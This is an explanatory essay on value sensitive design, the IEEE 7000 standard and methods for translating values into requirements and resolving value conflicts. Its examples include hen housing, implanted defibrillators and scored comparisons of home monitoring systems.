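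Choosing a theory for each project has a drawback, however, because someone has to make the choice. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, points out that one proposal meant to avoid the naturalistic fallacy advances no particular moral theory and leaves the designer to decide which one to apply. A team could then pick whichever theory supports its design. In *Values and Pragmatic Action*, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) described two attempts to bring ethics into technical design groups. According to the review, the difficulties they met included justifying a values framework, competing values, and the uncertain role of the team member who advocates for values. Researchers have since run experiments on using ethical theories to draw out more values, but a longer list would not meet Manders-Huits's objection, which concerns the reasons for acting on those values.

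In 2016, 41 researchers met in Leiden to plan the next decade of value sensitive design (VSD). *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) still lists as open questions whether VSD should commit to an ethical framework and who would decide.

### Starting from a list of values

The 2006 chapter lists thirteen values that often matter in computer systems, including human welfare, privacy, trust, courtesy, calmness and environmental sustainability. Friedman and colleagues call the list a heuristic and say it is incomplete.

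Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in 2009 that such a list still does harm. Naming some values raises their standing above those left out, and a researcher who arrives with a list will tend to sort what people say into its categories. They wanted designers to begin with how people in a particular place express what they care about, and used three case studies to show how. There is some evidence that lists miss even familiar values. Oliver Burmeister, John Weckert and Christina Williamson studied older people in Australia and in 2011 proposed adding freedom.

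*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* similarly warns that treating the conceptual investigation as a separate stage may give the impression that a team can define its key values before it knows the local context. It also calls for a stricter test of which values to include. It defines moral values as those that override others, so the value of a walk in the woods does not qualify, and it questions whether sharing and access, two values in a vaccine programme it discusses, meet this definition.

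Calling the list only a heuristic answers the objection that it is presented as complete. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the list steers people, since a checklist steers most strongly when its user is short of time. But working without a list has drawbacks that critics of the list tend to overlook. The people crossing the plaza did not know the screen existed, so they had not worried about it. If they had talked freely about what mattered to them there, surveillance might never have come up.

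This reflects a disagreement about whether any values are universal. Friedman and colleagues claimed in 2006, as a finding of psychology and anthropology, that some are, though cultures express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms but have customs that secure some privacy. The more abstractly one describes a value, the more universal it looks. That may be right and still not help designers much, because they have to build for the specific form a value takes.

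The most substantial reply on these points came from within the project, in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012) by Alan Borning and Michael Muller. Borning had co-written the 2006 chapter and helped develop UrbanSim. Borning and Muller advised their colleagues to soften the claim about universal values and to say where any list of values came from and whom it was written for. They also wanted publications to include more of participants' own voices and to state who the researchers were and what they believed. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry had moved in the same direction by 2019, holding that VSD has no definitive answer on universal values.

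These changes largely answer the objection from Le Dantec and colleagues and partly answer the one about unearned authority. They do not address Manders-Huits's objection, and probably make it more pressing. The more a team defers to a community's values, the more it needs a reason to refuse when the community values something unjust. The claim that certain values are universal used to provide at least the beginnings of such a reason.

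### Who can decide

A stakeholder list can name a bank and a borrower as if they could affect the outcome equally. In their workshop paper, Friedman and colleagues admit that VSD has "not directly addressed the issue of power". They write that many projects have assumed that the team's own practices, company policy or the law would support doing the right thing. They include researchers in the criticism, because researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding.

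Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, show how much this matters when a product depends on somebody else's platform. (Mattis Jacobs, the first author, is not the Jacobs who wrote with Huldtgren.) Some iPhone apps inferred users' locations from the network addresses of nearby devices, which got round the phone's limits on location data. In 2017 Apple cut off access to those addresses, which protected users but also broke apps that had needed them to provide network services. The developers of those apps could not try a design that kept both the privacy and the function, because Apple had already decided what privacy would mean. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a meaningful use of VSD is "virtually non-viable" for developers in that position.

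When no single company is in charge, people can refuse a decision about whose values count. After a thief took about $55 million from a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, the core developers issued an update that undid the theft. They put the community's trust ahead of the principle that nobody can rewrite the record. The update applied only to those who installed it. Most miners, who run the computers that validate transactions, installed it, but a minority kept the old version going as a separate currency. Even a good analysis of everyone's values would not have predicted this split without also identifying who could refuse the update.

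Friedman and Hendry conceded in 2019 that VSD "has not yet explicitly addressed how to handle differences in power". The 2006 chapter refers designers to Participatory Design for ways of evening out power within a group, which can help in a workshop but not against a platform owner who never attends. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that designers who can choose their platform consider its owner's power when doing so, and they look to competition authorities and other regulators for the rest. This is sensible, though it puts the remedy largely outside VSD. Designers could modestly improve the method itself by recording, beside each group's values, which decisions that group can make or block.

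### The same dispute in responsible innovation

People who work on responsible innovation disagree in a similar way about whether their framework should say what innovation is for. Von Schomberg thinks it should, and he takes the goals from the European Union's treaties, calling them "normative anchor points". The argument for their legitimacy is that elected governments negotiated and ratified the treaties, so an official who applies the goals is not imposing a private morality. The goals also give the official grounds to reject a project that everyone involved likes.

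The goals in the European Union's treaties conflict with one another, and they include economic growth and competitiveness. When these goals are used to judge whether innovation is responsible, a citizen who doubts that more growth is desirable has to dispute the standard itself. The goals also have little authority outside Europe. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo has no particular reason to judge its work by them.

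Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten specify how decisions should be made and leave the ends open to discussion. On this view, a decision about a new technology gets its legitimacy from the openness of the process that produced it. The approach can be applied more easily in different settings, and it lets people question a project's purpose as well as its side effects. But it gives them no basis for saying that a well-run process has reached the wrong answer, the same problem Manders-Huits identified with surveys. If a town holds an exemplary consultation and then approves a camera system aimed at a minority, a critic relying only on procedure can object only that the consultation must have been flawed somewhere.

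In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), Michiel van Oudheusden argued that frameworks relying on deliberation pay too little attention to politics, in two respects. First, participants have unequal resources and use them to get their own definition of the problem accepted. A retired bus driver may get the same speaking time as a company with a full-time policy staff but have much less chance of setting the terms. Second, the choice to use deliberation is itself political. Handling an issue through structured conversation, when people might otherwise have fought it out through a strike, a lawsuit or an election, favours those who do well in such conversations.

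Van Oudheusden's criticism applies most strongly to the procedural version, which relies on the procedure alone to justify its choices. It also applies to von Schomberg's definition, which depends on innovators and other groups becoming responsive to one another as well as on treaty goals. Those goals do not make a powerful firm listen, but they give a weaker party something to appeal to when the firm does not.

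The two positions overlap, because a commitment to procedure already contains some substance. Inviting everybody to speak presupposes that everybody's view deserves a hearing, and a participant who denies this is rejecting a value, much like someone who rejects one of von Schomberg's goals. UrbanSim's designers acknowledged this when they named democracy as one of the values they would not leave to the stakeholders. A research funder that prefers the procedural route could do the same by publishing, before the consultation begins, the few outcomes it would not fund even if every participant agreed on them.

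## Turning values into engineering requirements

Once a team has decided which values to serve, someone has to turn them into design requirements, which are statements of what the product must have or be able to do. Each requirement must be specific enough for an engineer to carry out and a tester to check. UrbanSim's programmers could not write code for fairness in general, but they could draw a map detailed enough to simulate walking, which was one of the things the designers' promise of fairness required.

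Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, thought that writers on VSD had paid little attention to this step. His 2013 chapter *Translating Values into Design Requirements* proposed a tool for it called the value hierarchy.

### Defining a value and specifying it

In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) distinguishes conceptualising a value, which means explaining what it is in general, from specifying it, which means working out what it requires of a particular product in a particular setting. Specifying a value takes detailed knowledge of that setting.

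Van de Poel uses a health app to show how designers' conception of privacy affects what they have to build. If they understand privacy as secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a time. If they understand it as control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that keeps track of those decisions. A third view, from Helen Nissenbaum, is that information should flow according to the norms of its setting, so that patients' records go to their doctors but not to their employers. Designers who hold this view have to settle the rules beforehand and build them in. Their app would presumably block users from sending their records to an employer, which the app based on control would allow.

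### The value hierarchy

A value hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms are prescriptions, such as an aim the design should achieve or an action its makers should avoid.

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), a summary of his chapter, explains that the designers of the battery cage aimed mainly for economic efficiency, with requirements for the number of eggs per hen and the amount of feed needed to produce them. When animal welfare became a public concern, regulators used ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions, to clarify what welfare involved. Ethologists identified things hens need to do. These became norms, and in 1999 an EU directive set numerical requirements for them. The directive allowed either "enriched" cages or cage-free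 systems such as barns.

| Norm | Enriched cage | Cage-free system |
|---|---|---|
| Enough living space | 750 cm² per hen | At most nine hens per square metre of usable area |
| Somewhere to lay | A nest | One nest for every seven hens, or larger shared nests |
| Freedom to scratch and dustbathe | Litter that allows pecking and scratching | 250 cm² of littered area per hen, covering at least a third of the floor |
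| Rest on perches | 15 cm of perch per hen | 15 cm of perch per hen |

Each level of the hierarchy makes the one above it more specific. Welfare in a hen house includes enough living space, which in an enriched cage means 750 cm² per hen, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check this with a tape measure.

Each item in the hierarchy serves the one above it. The farmer installs a perch so that the hens can rest, and provides for rest for the sake of their welfare. The relation runs only upward and ends at something people want for its own sake. Working upward can identify the values behind an existing product. Asking what a battery cage's low feed consumption is for leads to economic efficiency, even if nobody on the design team wrote that value down.

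None of these steps is a logical deduction. "Enough space" does not imply 750 cm², and someone could reasonably defend a larger or smaller figure, so the importance of animal welfare does not automatically justify the number. To test the move from a value to its norms, Van de Poel asks whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are sufficient to do it justice. A roomy cage without a nest would fail the second test.

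The tests can rule out a poor specification, but they often leave several good ones. The directive's two columns come from the same value and the same four norms, yet one leads farmers to buy stacked cages and the other to build open barns. Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) reports that some EU countries invested heavily in enriched cages after the ban on conventional ones, while others moved more decisively to cage-free systems.

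People who care about hens also disagree about cages. Savory, in *Laying hen welfare standards*, points out that farmers adopted cages to improve hens' health, and argues that cages have more advantages than disadvantages. He asks why the public worries more about normal behaviour than about the other four of the Five Freedoms, a British list of welfare standards that also covers hunger, discomfort, disease and fear. Compassion in World Farming argues in *Higher welfare systems for laying hens* that no cage, enriched or not, meets hens' full physical and behavioural needs. The hierarchy cannot settle this dispute, but it does show that the two sides agree on the value and disagree about how much each norm should count.

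Van de Poel wants designers to make such judgements openly, especially when the design affects other people. The RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, does this by publishing a separate document that gives the reasons for some of its standards for laying hens, generally those that go beyond the law and that its staff could have set at a range of levels. A software team could explain each of its thresholds in a sentence or two beside the number.

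### IEEE 7000, a standard for the whole process

The hierarchy organises requirements but doesn't specify who should write them, when, or what a company should do if managers ignore them. In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, began work on a procedure that would cover these points. Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, wrote the first draft and was vice-chair of the working group. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the group answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text of IEEE 7000-2021 in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active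 and offers it free.

The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), sets out five processes. To conform, a project must do whatever the text marks with "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation.

The team begins with context exploration. It writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system and in what setting. It also identifies the stakeholders and studies whether the idea is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, gives the example of mapping software, where this work should reveal that someone could use the product to track a relative.

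In the next process, the team elicits and ranks values. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) lists three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy, that the team puts to a broad group of stakeholders. The utilitarian question is what good and harm the system would do if people used it at scale. The virtue ethics question is what it would do to people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which principles the project team thinks are important enough to preserve in society. If the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the team adds a question based on that.

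The questions are meant to bring out values that standard lists omit. Spiekermann and Winkler give an example from 2017, when the American version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a sad user that it wished it had arms to cuddle them, while its Russian counterpart replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The first answer promotes compassion and the second toughness, and neither value appears in the usual corporate commitments to transparency, fairness and privacy.

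The team then sorts the answers into groups. Each group has a core value, such as privacy, and a set of value qualities, the particular ways the system could serve or damage that value. People worried about a voice assistant might mention secret recordings or the sale of transcripts. The answers rarely cover everything that matters, so the team uses law and philosophy to complete each group. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. Among other criteria, they consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. The team also checks the ranking against the law and international guidelines.

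In the third process, the team turns the ranked values into ethical value requirements. In the fourth, risk-based design, it identifies what might cause the system to fail to meet each requirement. The team calls each possible cause a threat and devises a control to prevent it. The first three rows below come from an example in Spiekermann and Winkler's article, and the last two illustrate how a team might continue it.

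| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Users can consent easily, using information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople understand |
| Threat | The notice uses legal terms that most users misread |
| Control | The company does not release the notice until eight in ten lay testers can correctly say who will receive their data |

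Some requirements have nothing to do with code. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a fashion shop's tracking app with a button that calls an assistant. The button is useless unless the shop hires enough assistants, so that requirement goes to management. For critical values such as health, the team makes a fuller assessment, estimating how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and recording the risk that remains after controls are in place.

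Transparency management, the fifth process, runs alongside the other four. The team keeps information about its decisions and shares it with the people concerned. The central record is the Value Register, which uses numbered entries to link each core value to the controls that protect it. After release, the team can record whether the expected benefits or any new harms have appeared, and repeat the analysis if necessary.

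The standard also assigns roles. The Value Lead knows enough ethics and engineering to guide the work, but is not "the person in charge of ethics", because everyone on the project shares that responsibility. Other roles include a Top Management Champion, a Risk Lead, a User Advocate and a Transparency Manager. *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, a page from an open-source project, tries to match these to the roles in Scrum, a common way of organising software teams. It suggests that the product owner, who decides what the team builds next, might serve as senior product manager, Risk Lead and User Advocate, but notes that the goals of these roles may conflict. This concern is reasonable because the person responsible for the product's commercial success would also be speaking for the users it might harm.

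### How the standard differs from VSD

Spiekermann and Winkler credit VSD with more than 200 case studies, but complain that it never produced a strict process for companies to follow consistently. VSD's flexible order suits a research team that has time to go back and redefine its terms, as the cookie project did. A company with several departments and a deadline may get more from a procedure that fixes who does what, and the numbered register makes it easier to see afterwards where a value was lost.

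The standard also partly answers Manders-Huits's criticism that VSD lacks an explicit ethical theory, since it requires the team to use three. But the team uses them mainly to generate values. If the utilitarian answers favour a feature and the duty-based answers oppose it, the people doing the ranking must decide between them. Those people include the company's executives, so the standard is more explicit than VSD about who decides but does not give outsiders much more power over the decision.

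Spiekermann and Winkler share Le Dantec and colleagues' distrust of ready-made lists of values, and offer some evidence. One group of students, who had read a list that included privacy, judged privacy the main ethical issue with the fashion shop's tracking app. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to older customers, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because only the students without it had met customers. The standard itself has an annex of typical ethical values, which a hurried team could easily use as a checklist.

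There is no good evidence on which approach leads to better products. Winkler, who helped to write the standard and took his doctorate under Spiekermann, notes that nobody has ever built the same software in parallel under competing frameworks. In an experiment in his thesis, starting from the standard's kind of value produced fewer functional requirements (statements of what the system should do) than starting from goals or user requirements. The number of requirements is a crude measure, but the result casts some doubt on the claim that the method gives teams more product ideas.

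### Who has used it

Most of the published results come from the people who developed the method. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, Spiekermann and Winkler report that innovation management students identified 54 distinct ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Across three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. In the 2021 launch announcement on Business Wire, Spiekermann said that test users had found ten issues per person. These figures show that the questions prompt people to think of many issues, but not how many of the harms were likely or how many a competent team would have noticed anyway.

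At the telemedicine company, the business purpose was already fixed when the analysis began, and managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler concluded that the work must start in the earliest phases of a product, and that applying it to an existing system takes heavy investment. The chief technology officer of Yoma, UNICEF's online platform for young people, told Spiekermann that the method meant an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system. He would still "definitely use it again", because he thought it served stakeholders better than the usual founder's mentality. This is one user's opinion, given in an interview with the method's principal author.

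Other uses have followed, mostly in Austria. The training company ibis acam used the method to assess the introduction of new business software, and a European project applied it to cultured meat and seafood. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) interviewed people about the standard's origins and early adoption.

Certification has so far focused on individuals. Austrian Standards' *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90* (2024) sets out the knowledge and skills a person needs to become a certified Value-based Engineering Ambassador. The certificate is evidence that its holder understands the standard, but it does not assess the products they have worked on.

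The City of Vienna announced a more ambitious plan in October 2024. It would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, the portal where residents deal with its administration, and it wanted at least one certification against the standard. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* lists the standard's place in the city's strategy as one of the method's achievements. In September 2025 the City of Vienna (2025) published an AI strategy for all municipal departments that builds on the same digital agenda. But two years after the announcement there is no clear public evidence that mein.wien has been certified, or that the method changed any of its features. The city earned its IEEE certification mark for AI ethics earlier, under a separate programme called CertifAIEd.

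### Meeting the requirement and missing the value

A product can pass every test and still fail to uphold the value the tests were meant to protect. A farmer may give each hen the required 750 cm² and length of perch, and Compassion in World Farming would still say that the hens lack a decent life. Meeting the requirements in the stricter column doesn't guarantee a decent life either, since Eurogroup for Animals stresses that the design and management of cage-free housing also have an important effect on welfare. The consent notice in the table above could pass its test with eight in ten attentive testers, but real users might click it away unread, as the cookie team found.

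Van de Poel describes a similar problem with energy use, where the value concerns total consumption while the requirement covers only the appliance. An appliance may meet a strict efficiency requirement, but people use it more because it is cheaper to run, and the saving disappears.

Part of the remedy is to test the result as well as the features. Compassion in World Farming's guide recommends assessing the welfare of the hens directly, alongside the specifications of the building. For software, that would mean checking some weeks after release whether users know who has their data. Such checks cost more than measuring features and the results come later, so a team needs both kinds. Van de Poel also recommends continued monitoring because specifications go out of date. For example, engineers had to specify safety differently for vessels made of plastics and composites than for steel ones.

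The standard works best when the team knows where people will use the system. According to its own text, it is less usable for a generic camera system or a computer chip with many uses. It gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, which matters particularly for trained models. It also depends on suppliers. Spiekermann and Winkler say that partners must be ready to give access to their systems, but many are not, and a small developer can hardly demand it of a company like Apple.

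Organisational support is another weak point. Spiekermann and Winkler write that companies "must" meet certain conditions, including dedication from the top and enough time and resources. The published standard puts these conditions in an introduction that is formally not part of it, and describes them as making the standard easier to apply. A company could therefore follow the five processes while giving the team too little time to do them well.

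Finally, conformity means that a company followed the standard's process. According to the standard's text, using it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people involved. The standard also does not prescribe what is ethical. A firm could consult widely, rank convenience above privacy as far as the law allowed, document the decision perfectly, and still conform. The documentation would still be useful, because a customer or regulator who saw the Value Register could find the decision and challenge it, which they could not do with only a certificate.

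## Deciding when values conflict

Some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate wirelessly, which lets doctors adjust them without bringing equipment into the sterile part of an operating room. In 2008, researchers showed that a stranger with cheap home-made equipment could also connect to one model of defibrillator and change its settings, read private information about the patient or make it deliver a large shock. A password would stop the stranger, but it might also prevent staff at an unfamiliar hospital from switching the defibrillator off before an emergency operation, which they need to do so that it does not shock the patient by accident.

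Denning, Borning and colleagues studied this conflict between security and safety in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010). They described the danger as low at the time, because the hacked model worked only at short range, but warned that longer-range devices could increase it. A value hierarchy can turn both values into precise requirements, but it has no rule for choosing when no design fully meets both. There are several methods for deciding, but few VSD projects report which one they used.

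### Redesigning the product

The most attractive method is to find a design that makes the choice unnecessary, or at least less painful. Denning and colleagues examined one candidate, a computerised wristband. The implant accepts commands only from authorised equipment while the patient wears the wristband, but from any hospital's equipment once it is taken off. Emergency staff can therefore still access the implant if the wristband is lost in a crash, which they couldn't do if the patient lost a bracelet engraved with a password. An attacker could also pull the wristband off, but the patient would probably notice, and somebody with that much physical control has other ways to do harm.

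The Dutch did something similar on a much larger scale in the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. After the flood of 1953 they planned to close it with a dam, which would have protected people but destroyed a saltwater habitat and its shellfish industry. Engineers instead built a barrier with gates that normally stay open but close in storms. It cost far more than a dam, and the tides behind it are weaker than before, so the barrier reduced the conflict but did not end it.

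Designs that accommodate conflicting values are easier to find early. Friedman and Hendry compare two ways to build a mobile phone that interacts with devices around it. If the phone announces itself to every receiver nearby, designers who later want to protect privacy have to contain a signal it already sends. If the phone listens for other devices and then decides whether to respond, it can stay silent. Friedman and Hendry advise designers to treat conflicting values as constraints on what they can build, usually not as an either/or choice, but they admit that a design that supports one value sometimes directly hinders another.

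A redesign can also affect a value that was not part of the original conflict. The wristband reduces the conflict between security and safety, but the patient has to wear a visible sign of illness every day. Denning and colleagues included it in their study partly to learn how it would affect people's self-image and convenience.

### Respecifying the values

A team can also reconsider what each value requires. Household refrigerators once used coolants that damage the ozone layer. After governments phased these out, one replacement did not burn but strongly warmed the climate, while another, isobutane, had little effect on the climate but was flammable. Safety therefore conflicts with protecting the environment if it requires a coolant that cannot burn. But isobutane is acceptable if safety requires only a very low risk of fire in use, because a household refrigerator needs little of it,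 usually well under 150 grams, and engineers can keep sparks away from it. It is now the usual coolant in European household refrigerators.

The new specification was better because it came closer to the reason people care about flammability. But changing a specification is also easy to abuse. A company could redefine privacy as compliance with the law and announce that its conflict between privacy and profit had disappeared. Van de Poel's test from the previous section, which asks whether the revised norms still do justice to the value, helps guard against this. The team can also ask whether it would have accepted the new wording before knowing which design it favoured.

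### Scores and minimum thresholds

If a conflict remains, engineers often use weighted scoring. The team scores each design on each value, multiplies each score by a weight for that value's importance, and adds the results. Outsiders can see the team's priorities in the weights and check whether changing one changes the result.

Suppose a team is comparing three systems that let relatives check on an older person who lives alone. System A is an alarm button, B is a set of motion sensors, and C is a camera that is always on. The team scores each system out of 10 for privacy and safety, and gives the two values weights that add up to 1, so a privacy weight of 0.3 means a safety weight of 0.7.

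| System | Privacy | Safety | Total, privacy weight 0.3 | Total, privacy weight 0.45 | Total, privacy weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: button | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.0 |
| B: sensors | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C: camera | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

No weighting makes B the best option. If the privacy weight is *w*, A's total is 4 + 5*w*, B's is always 6, and C's is 9 − 6*w*. B matches or beats A only if *w* is at most 0.4, and it matches or beats C only if *w* is at least 0.5, so it can't do both. Averaging the scores of A and C gives 6 for privacy and 6.5 for safety, which is slightly better than B. A weighted sum can never rank first an option that falls short of such an average, even if that option looks like a sensible compromise.

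If the team instead requires a minimum of 5 on each value, A fails on safety and C fails on privacy, so the winner changes to B even though the scores are the same. With a minimum of 4, A also qualifies, and equal weights then favour A over B by 6.5 to 6. With a minimum of 7, no system qualifies. If the team multiplies each system's two scores, A and B tie at 36 and C comes last with 27.

The choice of decision rule is a moral one. Adding scores allows a large gain in one value to make up for a loss in another. Setting a minimum score for a value prevents this when the value falls below it. Someone who finds it degrading to be filmed in their own kitchen may not accept that better fall detection makes up for the indignity, and a minimum represents that view better than a sum does. A team should choose the rule, and give its reasons, before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick whichever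 rule favours the system it already likes.

Minimum thresholds suit values that people regard as rights or basic protections. The European rules on space for laying hens work this way, because a farmer cannot make up for a cramped cage by providing a longer perch. With thresholds, the team also doesn't have to decide how much privacy a unit of safety is worth. But a design that falls just below one threshold fails however good it is otherwise, and a design gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. Several designs may pass, or none, and the team then needs another method.

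Weighted scoring needs a defensible source of weights, and one popular technique for setting them is the best worst method. A person names the most and least important values, then rates on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important the top value is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the bottom value. Suppose an expert rates safety as 2 times as important as privacy and 8 times as important as cost, and privacy as 4 times as important as cost. These ratings are consistent, because 2 × 4 = 8, and they give weights of 8/13 for safety, 4/13 for privacy and 1/13 for cost. If the ratings are inconsistent, a formula finds the weights that fit them most closely, and the size of the remaining mismatch measures the inconsistency. For ten values the method takes 17 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45.

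The technique organises one person's judgement but doesn't show that this person should be the one to decide. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), which discusses VSD as a way to involve communities in designing fusion power, reports that more researchers now advocate the best worst method for ranking conflicting values. It adds that the method relies on expert opinion, and that some researchers worry it may overlook or misrepresent what individual users value. In the invented example, an expert who rated safety as twice as important as privacy would choose the camera, but the person living with it might have given the opposite rating.

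### When there is no common scale

Weighted scoring assumes that some amount of safety is worth a given amount of privacy. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both. If the team in the example could only rank the systems, A would come first on privacy and third on safety, B second on both, and C third on privacy and first on safety. Adding the ranks would tie all three at 4. The systems came out differently in the table only because the scoring treated points on the two scales as comparable.

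Some choices are easy even when the values involved are incommensurable. If a system gave up a trivial amount of privacy and saved many lives, most people would call it better without needing a common unit. Closer cases, such as the button and the camera, are harder, and a family might be unable to say that either is better. The two don't seem to be equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the button, such as a longer battery life, should make it the better option, but many families would still find the choice as hard as before.

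The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Atay Kozlovski, another philosopher, brought this idea into value-sensitive design. Kozlovski examined three methods for resolving value conflicts in design and argued that each has merits but none accounts for incommensurability, and that adding parity would improve all three.

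More research may help if one option is better and the team does not know which, but if the options are on a par, more measurement will not settle the choice. Finer weights will only make the comparison look more precise than it is. The team can then commit to one option and take responsibility for it, or offer both and let people choose.

It is hard to tell the two situations apart. Some philosophers doubt that parity exists and think "better" is merely vague in such cases. A team in a hurry could also declare two designs on a par without comparing them carefully. So it makes sense to use the idea after the team has removed designs that fall below a minimum and designs that another beats on every value.

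At that point somebody has to use judgement, weighing the reasons in the particular case without a formula. Judgement can take in details that scores leave out, such as whether the older person asked for the system or the relatives imposed it. But it is hard for outsiders to check, and the most senior person's preference can easily pass for the team's considered view. Because VSD does not adopt an ethical theory, designers have little guidance on what counts as a good reason.

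Writing down the reasons for a decision helps, as does regular review by people who know the designers' sympathies. Friedman and colleagues describe such reviews in UrbanSim. The designers tended to favour the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental values and economic development even-handedly, so the team scheduled periodic design reviews to make sure it kept that promise.

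### Value dams and flows

VSD's best-known method for these conflicts relies on what stakeholders object to. Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced it in *Value tensions in design* (2007), a study of CodeCOOP, a system that engineers at a large software company used to share code and answer one another's questions. Both the people who asked questions and those who answered them cared about their reputations. The company wanted colleagues to be aware of one another's work, which could intrude on privacy.

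The team asked people how particular features affected a value. Friedman and Hendry say that this works better than asking people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. In their sample question about anonymous replies, people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree with the statement "I would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply to a question."

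The team then uses the answers to remove all value dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose. Among the remaining options, it gives priority to value flows, which many stakeholders find appealing. Researchers have put the cut-off for a dam at roughly 7–10%. Friedman and colleagues call this a heuristic and regard the right figure as an open question. For a flow, they say only "a good percentage".

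The order of the steps matters. Suppose 120 of 200 engineers like a public ranking of the top contributors and 30 strongly object. A majority vote would adopt the ranking, but the dam removes it because 15% object. The rule suits a system that depends on voluntary contributions, because people who hate a feature may stop using the whole system, while those who like it would probably manage without it. It also gives minorities some protection.

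In CodeCOOP, the method led to decisions about both software and management. The technical features included anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used the system. The company also had to decide how, if at all, annual performance reviews would reward contributions. These decisions had to fit together, because an option to post anonymously is little help to an engineer whose manager expects a count of contributions.

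Alexei Czeskis and colleagues used the same method for a phone application that lets parents monitor teenagers, where trust conflicts with safety. They identified some data the application should not collect, and other data it should collect but share only in an emergency.

Denning and colleagues extended the method in their study of heart devices. They interviewed 13 patients and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems, including the engraved bracelet, three versions of the wristband, and a future implant that would recognise an emergency and open access by itself. Two of the systems were barcodes tattooed on the skin, one visible only under ultraviolet light. People at computer security conferences had often suggested tattoos because they can't be lost. The researchers expected patients to dislike the idea, partly because prisoners in concentration camps were tattooed, and included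 it to test that expectation.

Besides security and safety, the patients cared about their self-image and about avoiding unwanted cultural and historical associations, and they found some technically workable systems undesirable. Denning and colleagues therefore looked for a set of systems that would together appeal to most of the patients, rather than a single best one. This is a sensible response when people weigh the same values differently. But offering several systems creates complications for usability, regulation and economics, which the researchers discuss. An emergency doctor, for example, would have to work out which system an unconscious patient had.

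The study also shows how much one person can change a percentage in a small group. One patient out of 13 is 7.7%, so a single strong objection would remove a system with a cut-off of 7%, but it would take two with a cut-off of 10%. Interviews can uncover reasons that designers had missed, but 13 people are too few to rely much on the percentages.

A more basic problem is that the method counts objections without judging their merits. If one driver in ten strongly opposes a bus lane, a strict dam would remove it, however much the lane helps people who cannot afford a car. The results also depend on who takes part. Patients are the obvious people to ask about a device in their chests, but they cannot say whether hospital staff could use it at three in the morning. Denning and colleagues later studied medical providers as well. The method works best when the objectors would bear the burden themselves,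 as with a tattoo. For other objections, the team needs to examine the reasons before letting a small group block an option.

### Asking the public to make trade-offs

In participatory value evaluation, a newer method, a large number of people consider the whole decision. Niek Mouter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed it for public policy. Participants see a list of options, the expected effects of each, and a limit such as a budget. They choose a set of options that stays within the limit and explain their choices. Researchers then use statistical models to estimate how much weight people gave each effect.

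In spring 2020, about 30,000 people in the Netherlands used the method to advise their government on eight ways of relaxing the coronavirus lockdown. They supported some relaxation, but not so much that it would badly overload the health system. They favoured reopening businesses such as hairdressers, and opposed exemptions for particular groups because they wanted the rules to unite people. The researchers calculated that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among people over 70.

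That last figure comes from people who had to consider consequences, so it is more informative than an expert's guess at what the public wants. But many participants might have refused to state such an exchange rate between lives if asked directly. The figure describes a pattern in their choices, and a government that used it to set policy would still have to justify treating older people's lives as worth less.

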